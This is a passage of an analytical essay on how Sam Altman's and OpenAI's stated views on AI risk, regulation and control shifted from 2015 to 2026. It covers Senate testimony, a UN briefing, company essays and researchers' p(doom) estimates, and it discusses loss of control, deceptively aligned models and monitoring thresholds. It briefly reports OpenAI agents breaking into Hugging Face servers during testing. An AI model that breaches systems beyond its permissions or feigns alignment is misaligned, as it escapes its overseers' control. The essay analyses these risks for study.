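| Strongest wording on risk in the written statement | Capabilities "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security" | "New risk areas" |
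| Extinction, existential risk or superintelligence in the written statement | Absent | Absent |
| Main requests | Licensing or registration, testing before release, international oversight | More infrastructure, and policy that keeps innovation in America |
| When AGI might arrive | It "may take a long time" | During President Trump's time in office |

Much of the difference comes from the occasion. Blumenthal wanted to hear about dangers, while Cruz wanted to hear about obstacles. Altman could hardly have expected Cruz to welcome a proposal for a licensing agency. His 2023 worst-fear answer was a reply to a pointed question, and the 2025 attic story came from a speech he gave unprompted, so comparing the two doesn't show that he stopped worrying.

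Comparing Altman with the other witnesses at each hearing removes some of this problem, since they faced the same senators on the same day. In 2023 he wanted stricter rules than IBM did. In 2025 he was the least enthusiastic of four executives about a fairly mild form of government help with standards. Su's company sells chips and Intrator's sells computing capacity, so standards for AI models would probably affect them little. But Smith's company, like Altman's, builds and sells AI, and he said yes. So Altman's position on regulation changed, and the politics of each hearing cannot fully explain why.

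Altman's timeline for AGI makes his move away from licensing harder to justify by his own earlier reasoning. In 2023 he said that licensing was meant less for current models than for what would come "as we head towards artificial general intelligence". Two years later he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI before the end of Trump's term in January 2029. If licences were meant for AGI, and AGI was now less than four years away, the case for them had become stronger. He may have concluded that licensing would not work, or that falling behind China was the greater danger, but he gave no argument against his 2023 proposal in either his statement or his spoken opening.

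A small change in Altman's wording supports the same conclusion. In 2023 he told the senators that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had deployed "so far" vastly outweighed the risks, a judgement about ChatGPT that people could check against experience. In 2025 he was forecasting the effects of AGI, which did not yet exist, when he said he believed the good would "ultimately" outweigh the bad by orders of magnitude.

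### The Security Council, September 2026

On 23 September 2026, twelve days after the Fortune interview, Altman briefed the United Nations Security Council in New York. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Altman spoke after Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI*.

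Altman largely agreed with Bengio, but named two main dangers rather than Bengio's three. They were losing control of the future to AI and AI concentrating power in too few hands. According to *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, he described loss of control as progress so fast that people cannot keep up or intervene when they need to. He singled out recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of developing AI, as a reason for great caution. Mediafax reported that he also said alignment and safety techniques must advance at least as fast as capabilities.

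Altman told the Council that developers should not train a model unless they can make an "extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control, as EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026) words it. He also said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 percent or 0.1 percent.

The second statement is stricter than anything he had told Fortune, where the figures discussed ranged from 10 down to six. There are reasons to be that strict, since even a 0.1 percent chance of everyone's death amounts to about eight million expected deaths. But taken literally, the statement would stop nearly all work on the most advanced models, because no developer can prove that the risk is zero, and Altman had just told Fortune that he did not know how anyone could estimate the risk. In practice, the statement's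 effect therefore depends on the demand for a strong case. In the published accounts of the speech, he does not explain what would make a case strong enough or who could reject one.

In 2023 Altman proposed an agency that could take away a company's licence. In 2026 he asked for fast incident reporting and common standards for measuring capabilities, assessing risks and preserving human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. IT之家 reports that he would let each government decide how to fit the standards into its own law. This proposal goes well beyond his lukewarm answer to Cantwell but is looser than the licensing scheme he first proposed.

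Altman's UN audience was also receptive. Britain, France and China all wanted stronger rules, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), but the US government did not. The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* reported that Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI. Altman, who in 2025 had praised a chairman who opposed regulation, was now publicly asking for international standards that the White House disliked. But he opposed "doomerism" as well as "blind optimism", and letting governments write their own laws is compatible with the American preference for national institutions over a global regulator.

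Altman told the Council that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and promised that it would do so again, but he did not say when or what would trigger it. The August pause in training gives some support to his claim about the past. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since they called for the industry to "pace the frontier". Releasing a finished model does not break a rule about training the next one, but most people would not expect new releases from a company that is slowing down.

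Altman repeated in a November post on X, quoted by The Tribune, that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence. He wrote that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress", wording that leaves open whether it constrains anything now.

### What a prepared statement can be used for

Testimony is good evidence of what a speaker is willing to defend. Altman said under oath in 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, which anyone with access to the company's records could check. His request for licensing was just as definite, so reporters could see in 2025 that he had stopped making it. The rule he gave the Security Council can also be checked if someone outside OpenAI sees the case for control before a training run begins.

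These statements are poor evidence of what Altman privately believed. The 2025 statement is the mildest of the three, but within about four months of delivering it Altman sounded worried in his interviews with Theo Von and Tucker Carlson. OpenAI wanted something different from Congress by May 2025, but his fear may not have changed at all. The two written statements do not mention that he had ever spoken of the end of the world, and even the percentages he gave the Council were other people's estimates.

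## Signed essays and company announcements, 2015 to 2026

An author has more control over an essay than over an interview or a hearing, because they choose the subject, can't be interrupted, and can spend weeks on one sentence. If Altman and OpenAI gradually changed what they were willing to put their names to, the change should be visible in their essays and announcements.

Altman publishes essays on his own website and short posts on X. OpenAI publishes on the company's site, sometimes under the names of Altman or his colleagues and sometimes only under its own. A personal essay about the future and a statement of company policy have different purposes, so comparing a company post from 2023 with a personal essay from 2024 would be misleading. For each document, it matters whether its authors mentioned extinction or loss of control, treated alignment as unsolved, gave a probability, and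 committed the company to anything.

### Altman's 2015 essay

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman published a two-part essay on his blog. *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015) opened with the line calling superhuman machines a threat to humanity's existence, which Senator Blumenthal quoted to him in 2023. Altman wrote that the machine need not be evil. More probably, it "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing some other goal, because most goals could use resources that people are using. He compared this to washing our hands without any ill will towards the bacteria. He also recalled from his time as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted.

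This is the standard argument about misalignment. Altman's January 2023 joke about an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil" is harder to excuse because he had explained this argument himself eight years earlier and can hardly have misunderstood the safety researchers' concern.

In the second part, on regulation, Altman suggested that beyond a certain point developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network, and that self-improving software might need human approval for each round of improvement. He wanted the first superhuman machine to operate under a rule against harming humanity. "We currently don't know how to implement any of this," he wrote. He thought such a machine was probably decades away. He gave no odds of disaster, but wrote that the good outcome was, in his opinion, "not the default case". He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario".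 Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic, and his September 2026 essay on slowing down prompted Altman's own posts on the subject.

### Five months in 2023

Altman returned to the danger in February 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on OpenAI's site. He warned that a misaligned superintelligence "could cause grievous harm to the world", and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in the technology could do the same. He noted that some people in the field think the risks of AGI are fictitious, and wrote that OpenAI would be delighted if they were right, "but we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". This describes how OpenAI planned to act but doesn't show how likely Altman thought a catastrophe was, since he could have written it with almost any non-negligible probability in mind.

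He wrote that more powerful models would require new alignment techniques, and tests to show when current techniques were failing. As in the StrictlyVC interview a month earlier, he thought it a mistake to treat safety and capabilities separately. But he added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase.

Altman also described several constraints on OpenAI. A cap on shareholders' returns gave it less reason to deploy something catastrophic for profit, and its nonprofit could override commercial interests and cancel obligations to shareholders. Its charter had a clause about helping other organisations with safety instead of racing them late in AGI development. He thought that companies like his should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and promised more detail later that year. OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring. In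 September 2026 Altman was still describing independent auditors as an idea that excited OpenAI.

*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a response on the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, compared Altman's essay to a hypothetical promise by ExxonMobil to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Altman pointed to some safeguards that already existed. But he left the most demanding measures, such as an outside review before training, for "some point" in the future, and OpenAI would have a large say in when that point had come.

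On 22 May Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published an essay on governing superintelligence on OpenAI's site. They gave "the possibility of existential risk" as a reason not to simply react to problems as they arise, and called the problem of making superintelligence safe "an open research question". They proposed international inspections of projects above a capability threshold, and coordination among developers, perhaps through an agreed limit on how much frontier capability could grow each year. They said companies could start on some of this voluntarily, but did not commit OpenAI to any of it. They considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies. They also argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, because they thought this would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail.

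Eight days later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Sutskever signed it, as did two other OpenAI co-founders, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Two weeks earlier Altman had told the Senate only that the technology could do "significant harm to the world".

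The statement was short enough that people with very different views could sign it. It gives no probability, date or mechanism, and it does not specify whether the AI or its users would cause the deaths. The comparison with nuclear war does not imply a probability either, because governments spend heavily on preventing nuclear war even though most people think it unlikely in any given year.

The announcement of the Superalignment team on 5 July was the most specific of the four. Leike and Sutskever named disempowerment and extinction as dangers and wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. They concluded from the limits of human feedback that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". They called for scientific and technical breakthroughs and aimed to solve the core problem in four years, but gave no probability of failure. They also made the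 only precise promise of the year, the 20 percent pledge.

These few months were unusual even for OpenAI. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023), a newsletter analysis of the May essay, found the word "superintelligence" in only two posts on the company's official blog since 2015, both from 2023. A count that starts in 2023 therefore starts at a peak, which would make almost any later level look like a decline. The newsletter's writer considered Altman sincere because he had held the same beliefs when he had nothing at stake.

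### Altman's essays after May 2024

Four months after Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, Altman published "The Intelligence Age" on his personal site. He thought superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days", a phrase Morris (2024) quoted in the headline of *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*. Two thousand days would have meant early 2030, and four thousand late 2035. In 2015 he had thought superintelligence was probably decades away.

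Altman did not mention extinction, loss of control or alignment by name. He came closest to alignment in a sentence quoted in Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024): "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems." Those problems may include alignment, but he did not say so. He admitted that the story would not be entirely positive and mentioned disruption to the labour market. According to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, he also warned that scarce computing power could lead to wars over AI or make it a tool for the rich. Building more data centres, which his company wanted to do, would reduce both dangers.

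In *Reflections*, published in January 2025, Altman looked back on two years of ChatGPT and on his firing. He was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and said it was now turning its attention to superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". He called iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive models gradually and learning about safety from their use, "the best way to make an AI system safe". He also wanted OpenAI to lead the world in alignment research and to guide that research with feedback from real applications. He thus conceded that alignment still needs research, but did not repeat Leike and Sutskever's statement, published on the company's site eighteen months earlier, that current methods will fail on superintelligence. He did not mention the Superalignment team, but wrote of departures in general that teams "tend to turn over as they scale" and that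 interests naturally diverge.

In June, Altman (2025) declared in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He called the way AI tools were helping researchers build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". His suggested path forward began with a step that was still unfinished, "Solve the alignment problem", by which he meant robustly guaranteeing that AI systems would pursue what people collectively want in the long term. The second step was to make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

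In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman used social media feeds as his example of misaligned AI, since they keep people scrolling against their own long-term wishes. He expected some things to "go really wrong", but also expected society to learn and adapt quickly, which assumes that society survives its mistakes. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked him for writing the essay but complained that he was trying to convince people everything would be fine "when very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". Altman had written something close to that in 2015. By 2025 he no longer described the default outcome as bad, and he did not explain whether or why he had changed his mind.

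### What the company published in the same period

OpenAI wrote less optimistically on its own site than its chief executive did on his. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a policy page from March 2025, names human misuse and misaligned AI as two of three broad categories of failure. OpenAI also wrote there that it expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years.

In *AI progress and recommendations*, an unsigned post published on 6 November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it regarded the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic", however large the benefits might be. It said that alignment research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. It also said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", which would require more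 technical work.

"Potentially catastrophic" is weaker than "human extinction", though it does not exclude it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023, a set of rules for assessing dangerous capabilities, had defined catastrophic risk to include existential risk, as well as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The rule against deployment is firmer than anything in the 2023 posts, but it is worded generally, as something "no one" should do, and does not specify who decides whether a system is under control. It also covers only deployment, so a company could train such a system without breaking the rule. In the same post, OpenAI asked for minimal new regulation of AI at about the current level of capability.

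Altman signed the next major statement, *Our principles* (2026), published on OpenAI's site on 26 April. He concentrated on spreading AI's power and benefits widely, but included "preventing catastrophic harm" among the company's responsibilities, with an engineered pathogen and cyberattacks as examples. He expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to make sure they had "sufficiently solved serious alignment, safety, or societal problems" before continuing.

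A reviewer in TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* felt that something had "definitely changed" since OpenAI's earlier statements. The commitments changed most clearly. In 2023, Altman had cited a charter clause about helping competitors instead of racing them. By April 2026, he expected to "collaborate" during certain periods, but did not say what would start or end one. He also reserved the right to change the principles, while promising to be open about when and why.

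In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for several months because it was unsure what people would do with it. Altman later wrote, "Obviously in retrospect that was a misplaced worry," though he credited the episode with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. GPT-2 did turn out to be harmless, but that is little evidence about the safety of models that can get into other companies' servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face three months after Altman wrote this.

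Another mid-year company post, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, was optimistic about AI but said powerful systems must remain "aligned with human intent, and subject to human control".

### The reversal of autumn 2026

Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote the first strong warning after the Hugging Face incident. His essay "An Alien Mind", published on 6 September, days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, called for extreme caution and for voluntary slowdowns until the laboratories had common safety standards, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). On Saturday 12 September, Altman publicly agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and two long posts on X followed on the Monday.

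In one of the posts, Altman described two ways in which AI could go very badly, both quoted in Scribner's *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (2026). The first was that humans might lose control to AI, which he called "unacceptable", adding that "we are unapologetically on Team Humanity". The second was that one person, company or country might gain enormous power from AI. To avoid both, the world would have to take a "narrow middle path". He had long held the second fear. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026) reported that on 23 August he told David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". His worry in that conversation was that a few companies would take control. The post, three weeks later, applied much the same idea to AI itself.

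The other post was about what laboratories should do. Amodei had said that companies could not coordinate a slowdown without an antitrust exemption. Altman replied that they could begin without one and needed the government mainly for international coordination, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine mal* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* has the longest English extracts. Altman wrote that pacing meant accepting slower progress than was possible, but not stopping. He also wrote that OpenAI now prepared "safety cases", explicit arguments that a step is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) that it expected to make a model significantly more capable.

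Altman explained this change by saying that the laboratories' earlier safety policies had been good for their time but focused too little on what happens during development, concentrating instead on the release of finished models. His confidence in iterative deployment had also rested on the assumption that the important lessons come after release, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

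In November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* measuring progress by how well a model predicts text or code. Loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens (pieces of text) in a sample, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure about the next token as someone guessing a coin toss. Exame reports that on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which with natural logarithms are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, but does not know what they will be.

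Pachocki wanted developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone" (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not his proposed limit. Exame points out that the measure has gaps. Laboratories use different data, so their figures are not directly comparable, and training after the initial stage can make a model more capable without affecting the perplexity measured earlier. Pachocki would therefore combine the measure with other tests. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

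Eight days later Altman and Brockman signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that keeping people in control justified both continuing to build AI and limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises their two principles: the capability gap between superintelligence and people should have limits, which can rise over time, and developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. OpenAI said the first threshold should depend on how well people can monitor a model, and that monitoring had become harder as models improved.

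Altman and Brockman gave a new argument for the first principle, that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became too much smarter than the people it served. In 2023 OpenAI had presented alignment as the main technical problem, and Leike and Sutskever had hoped to solve its core within four years. Now the company said that solving it would not be enough. Altman and Brockman also stated that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. In May 2023, with Sutskever, they had argued that trying to stop superintelligence was unexpectedly risky. The two positions are compatible, because one company can renounce superintelligence while others continue, but the emphasis is very different.

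In a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That was accurate at the time, since OpenAI had set no figure that would stop a training run. Altman himself called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI did commit to publishing its perplexity results over time, which gives competitors useful information, and it had paused some training in September. If OpenAI ever sets a limit, outsiders can use the published results to see how close it is.

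### The documents side by side

| Document | Published by | Extinction or loss of control | Alignment unsolved | Probability | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence, February 2015 | Altman | Extinction | Yes | None, but good outcome "not the default case" | None, as OpenAI did not exist |
| Planning for AGI and beyond, February 2023 | OpenAI, written by Altman | "As if these risks are existential" | Yes | None | Profit cap and nonprofit control, audits to come |
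| Governance of superintelligence, May 2023 | OpenAI, three signatories | "Existential risk" | Yes | None | None |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Extinction | Not discussed | None | None |
| Superalignment announcement, July 2023 | OpenAI, written by Leike and Sutskever | Both | Yes | None | 20 percent pledge |
| The Intelligence Age, September 2024 | Altman | Neither | Only as "remaining problems" | None | None |
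| Reflections, January 2025 | Altman | Neither | Research continues | None | None |
| The Gentle Singularity, June 2025 | Altman | Neither | Yes, as the first step | None | None |
| AI progress and recommendations, November 2025 | OpenAI, unsigned | "Potentially catastrophic", with control required | Yes | None | General rule against uncontrolled deployment |
| Our principles, April 2026 | OpenAI, written by Altman | "Catastrophic harm" | Yes | None | Openness about changes to the principles |
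| Posts on X, September 2026 | Altman | Loss of control | Techniques must stay ahead of capabilities | None | Safety cases before some training runs |
| People must remain in control, November 2026 | OpenAI, signed by Altman and Brockman | Loss of control | Still a limit on progress, in Altman's accompanying post | None | Publication of perplexity, but no fixed limit |

### Did the warnings fade?

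Altman's personal essays became milder. In 2015 he wrote that humanity might not survive superhuman machines, but he did not raise that possibility in the three essays of 2024 and 2025. All four essays appeared on his own blogs, so the change is visible without looking at the company's posts.

The claim is much weaker for OpenAI as a company. Its wording retreated from "existential" and "extinction" in 2023 to "potentially catastrophic" in November 2025, but it still listed misalignment as a danger and treated alignment as unfinished work. Ten months before the autumn of 2026, it also raised the possibility of slowing the whole field. The November 2025 post came eight months before the Hugging Face incident, which is a problem for anyone who dates the reversal to that incident.

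The statements appear to shift from extinction to abundance in May 2024, but their format and authorship changed at about the same time. The strong statements of 2023 were company posts and a joint declaration, while the mild ones that followed were personal essays. Sutskever helped write two of the 2023 documents and Leike one, and the acknowledgements of the May 2023 essay include Helen Toner, a board member who voted to fire Altman that November. After these people left, OpenAI had fewer authors inclined to write about extinction, whatever Altman believed. Their departure cannot be the whole explanation, because Altman himself had written "existential" in February 2023.

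Altman's interviews also suggest that he had not simply lost concern about AI risk. One month after publishing "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025, he told Theo Von that nobody knew what would happen next. The essay is a poor guide to what worried him, though it gives a good idea of what he wanted to announce at the time.

### Why emphasis is not an estimate

Altman's writing about benefits in 2024 does not show that he had changed his estimate of the risk. His readers may already have known his view, since newspapers around the world had reported on a statement about extinction that he signed. He was also raising enormous sums for data centres, which gave him a reason to emphasise benefits.

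Altman's changing timelines make it even harder to infer from his tone how likely he thinks disaster is. As an invented example, suppose that in 2015 a person saw a 10 percent chance of superintelligence by 2035, and a 50 percent chance of disaster if it came. The overall risk is 5 percent. Ten years later the same person is far more hopeful about alignment and puts the chance of disaster if superintelligence comes at 10 percent, but now sees an 80 percent chance that it will come by 2035. The overall risk has risen to 8 percent. Altman's own expected date moved from decades away to a few thousand days, so he could have become more relaxed about the technology while thinking disaster by 2035 more likely.

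Altman wrote about losing control of AI with much more urgency in September 2026 than in April, but he gave no figure in either month, so nobody can tell whether his estimate of the risk rose. He did explain a change in his view of where the danger arises. In January 2025 he thought gradual release was the best way to make AI safe, but in September 2026 he wrote that policies built around release had missed the risks of development.

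## Stated probabilities and Leike's 10 to 90 percent range

Altman gives no estimate of his own for the chance of disaster in his essays and speeches. People who collect such estimates usually list Leike's p(doom) as 10 to 90 percent. An interviewer suggested that range, and Leike accepted it after explaining why he would rather not give any numbers.

### The exchange with Wiblin

Rob Wiblin, head of research at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, interviewed Leike for its podcast about two weeks after OpenAI announced the Superalignment team. The episode came out in August 2023. A little over an hour in, Wiblin asked Leike for his p(doom), which Wiblin explained as the probability of "a very bad outcome from AI", and asked whether it had gone up or down over the past year.

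Leike said he didn't think the question was useful, because his answer would depend more on his current mood "than any actual property of the world". He thought the future could go really well or really badly, and that even individual researchers could affect which. To get an accurate probability, he would have to consider a huge number of possible futures, judge how likely each one was and add up the probabilities of the bad ones. He doubted this would help anybody. He was more interested in how, and how much, people could improve things.

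Wiblin then said he had not spent long on the question himself, but guessed the probability was more than 10 percent and less than 90. He thought that was high enough to make lowering it incredibly important and low enough to leave hope, and he did not expect the exact figure to affect his daily decisions much. "That's probably the range I would give too," Leike said. He went back to listing his reasons for optimism and never said whether his own estimate had changed.

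Wiblin's range mainly excludes people who think disaster is unlikely or nearly certain. A year earlier, in August 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10 percent or over 90, assuming that very powerful AI arrived soon. Leike was probably also declining to be confident either way.

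Giving a range of probabilities is odd, because a single probability already expresses uncertainty. Someone who knows nothing about a coin would put heads at 50 percent rather than "somewhere between 10 and 90". Leike's remark about his mood is the best available explanation of his range. He seems to have meant that he had no stable number to report.

### How later lists quote him

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* is a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. The page quotes Wiblin's guess in brackets before Leike's reply, so readers can see who chose the numbers, but it leaves out the remark about mood.

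PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, includes Leike in its *List of p(doom) values* without mentioning an interviewer. The list runs roughly from most to least pessimistic and includes comparisons such as Russian roulette and the yearly risk of a shark attack. Leike comes directly after Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI, who gave 50 percent, so PauseAI appears to have ranked Leike by the midpoint of his range, although neither he nor Wiblin mentioned 50 percent. The list warns that definitions differ and that people often leave out the time horizon, and it links each percentage to its source.

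Such lists became popular soon after the interview. Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric* (December 2023) offered to show readers how to calculate their own "score". Leike's answer makes a poor score because he could have become several times more or less worried and stayed within the range.

### Why he thought the plan would work

Leike was much clearer about his own project. He thought the team had a real way of attacking the alignment problem, which they could improve step by step, and that this approach was "pretty likely going to work". His optimism was also a topic of *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AXRP podcast episode from the same summer.

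Leike's optimism came partly from the success of language models. Like Altman at the StrictlyVC event that January, he thought they were more favourable to alignment than agents trained in games, because they already know a great deal about morality and what people care about. He added that developers can change the models' behaviour with fairly little extra data.

Leike's experience also encouraged him. When he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, he first thought they would more likely than not fail to make it work well in the time they had, but it worked. OpenAI later used the method to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, and people preferred a small InstructGPT model to an ordinary GPT-3 model about a hundred times its size.

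He conceded that these methods would not align superintelligence. But he argued that failure to align even today's systems should make everyone more pessimistic, so success should make people more optimistic. This reasoning is correct, though the effect may be small. For example, someone might put the chance that the full problem is solvable in time at 50 percent, and expect today's methods to succeed with 95 percent probability if it is solvable and 85 percent if it isn't. Success would then raise their estimate only to about 53 percent, while failure would lower it to 25 percent.

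Leike's other arguments were about the plan itself. He thought it was easier to judge work than to produce it. Most people can choose a good smartphone but could not build one, and employers can judge how well staff do jobs the employers could not do themselves. If that holds for alignment research, people can let an AI system do the research and check the results. Leike did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, and thought living humans might be unable to, but he thought the team only had to align one about as good as the best alignment researchers. That system could help align its successor, and so on up to superintelligence, with people checking at every step.

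Wiblin objected that a model may know exactly what people want without caring about it, and could pretend to share their goals "right up until the moment that it flips out on you". Leike agreed that this was central to the worries about alignment. He said understanding was an important first step, and his team was trying to work out how to get models to care. His argument from language models therefore addresses only understanding, the easier part of the problem.

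The argument about checking is also weaker than the smartphone example suggests. Someone who buys a bad phone finds out by using it, but Leike had said earlier in the interview that a model that truly wants to help and one that is only pretending "look exactly the same when we're looking". He had also said that people are terrible at finding bugs in code, and that fake research can survive peer review for decades. Judging alignment research could be easier than doing it and still be too hard. Leike recognised this, and said he worried much more about knowing how aligned a system is than about making it more aligned.

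Leike's forecast for the plan fits the lower part of the range better than the top. Suppose "pretty likely" means 70 percent, and the chance of a very bad outcome is 5 percent if the plan works and 50 percent if it fails. The total risk is then 18.5 percent (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 50). For the total to reach 90 percent, the risk after a success would have to be about 86 percent, even if failure meant certain disaster. It could be that high if other companies ignored the plan or people used aligned systems to fight a terrible war, but Leike did not say he expected this. He was speaking in conversation and probably never checked the two statements against each other.

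### A risk of what, and by when?

Wiblin did not define a "very bad outcome" or set a date. Two people could both accept 10 to 90 percent and still disagree widely about the risk, if one meant extinction by 2035 and the other meant any lasting damage by 2100.

The range also doesn't account for what governments and companies do about the danger. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to p(doom) for this reason. Some people give a high figure because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and others because they think it can but won't. According to the site, if most people are in the second group but everyone assumes they are in the first, high figures could discourage the effort that would have prevented the disaster.

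The difference can be large. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has written that political will for international coordination, together with heavy investment in safety, could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as calling the risk "very elastic to how much people try". Leike made a related point when he told Wiblin that humans have a lot of "causal ownership" over which way things go. Someone with that view could give 15 percent if people try hard and 50 percent if they don't. A single range would hide how much they think effort changes the risk, which is the most useful part of their view.

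### Which decisions the range can settle

Wiblin's claim that the exact figure would hardly affect his decisions is right for some decisions and badly wrong for others.

A research project that cut the risk by a twentieth would lower it by half a percentage point if the risk is 10 percent, and by 4.5 points if it is 90 percent. If the very bad outcome is everyone's death, those reductions would save 40 million and 360 million expected lives in a world of eight billion. A funder who would pay for the smaller benefit would also pay for the larger one, and so doesn't need to know where in the range the true risk is.

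This assumes that the project removes the same share of the risk at both ends of the range. It might remove a smaller share at 90 percent, since alignment is presumably very hard if the risk is that high. But even if the project were nine times less effective there, cutting the risk by one part in 180, it would still remove half a percentage point. The case for doing alignment research is therefore fairly robust.

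Suppose a government would stop the development of more powerful AI if the risk reached 30 percent. The government couldn't use Leike's range to decide, because the work would continue at 15 percent and stop at 60. With a limit of 10 percent, it would stop the work at any figure in the range. In September 2026, Altman called a risk of about 10 percent unacceptable, so by his standard Leike's whole range would be a reason to stop.

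A researcher choosing what to work on thus doesn't need to pursue the question further than Wiblin did, but a chief executive or regulator deciding whether to allow the next model does. The listeners Wiblin mainly had in mind were probably closer to the researcher's position.

Such figures are shocking partly because people inside and outside AI laboratories read them differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a laboratory, a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear a safety warning, and hardly anyone would board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. The public's reaction is reasonable, because someone too uncertain to go below 10 percent has given a good reason for caution, whether or not they meant the number as a forecast.

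### Figures from other OpenAI researchers

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that "AI doom" was 70 percent likely. He thought anyone who put it below about 20 percent was being very unreasonable, and the bottom of Leike's range is below that. He does not define doom or give a date in the passage that *If Anyone Builds It* quotes.

Paul Christiano published much more precise figures in April 2023, when he was running the Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and worked there from 2017 to 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete, at 20 percent. He put the chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period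 at 46 percent.

These figures overlap, so they shouldn't be added to get 66 percent. Subtracting the smaller from the larger leaves at least 26 percentage points for futures in which most people survive but humanity's prospects are ruined, even if every future in which most people die also counts as irreversibly damaged. Someone asking Christiano for his p(doom) could have received either figure, depending on what they meant. Both figures assume that somebody builds powerful AI, and the risk without that assumption would be lower.

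In September 2026 Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he wrote of a meaningful risk that rapid progress would soon lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years. He said the numbers expressed his subjective beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

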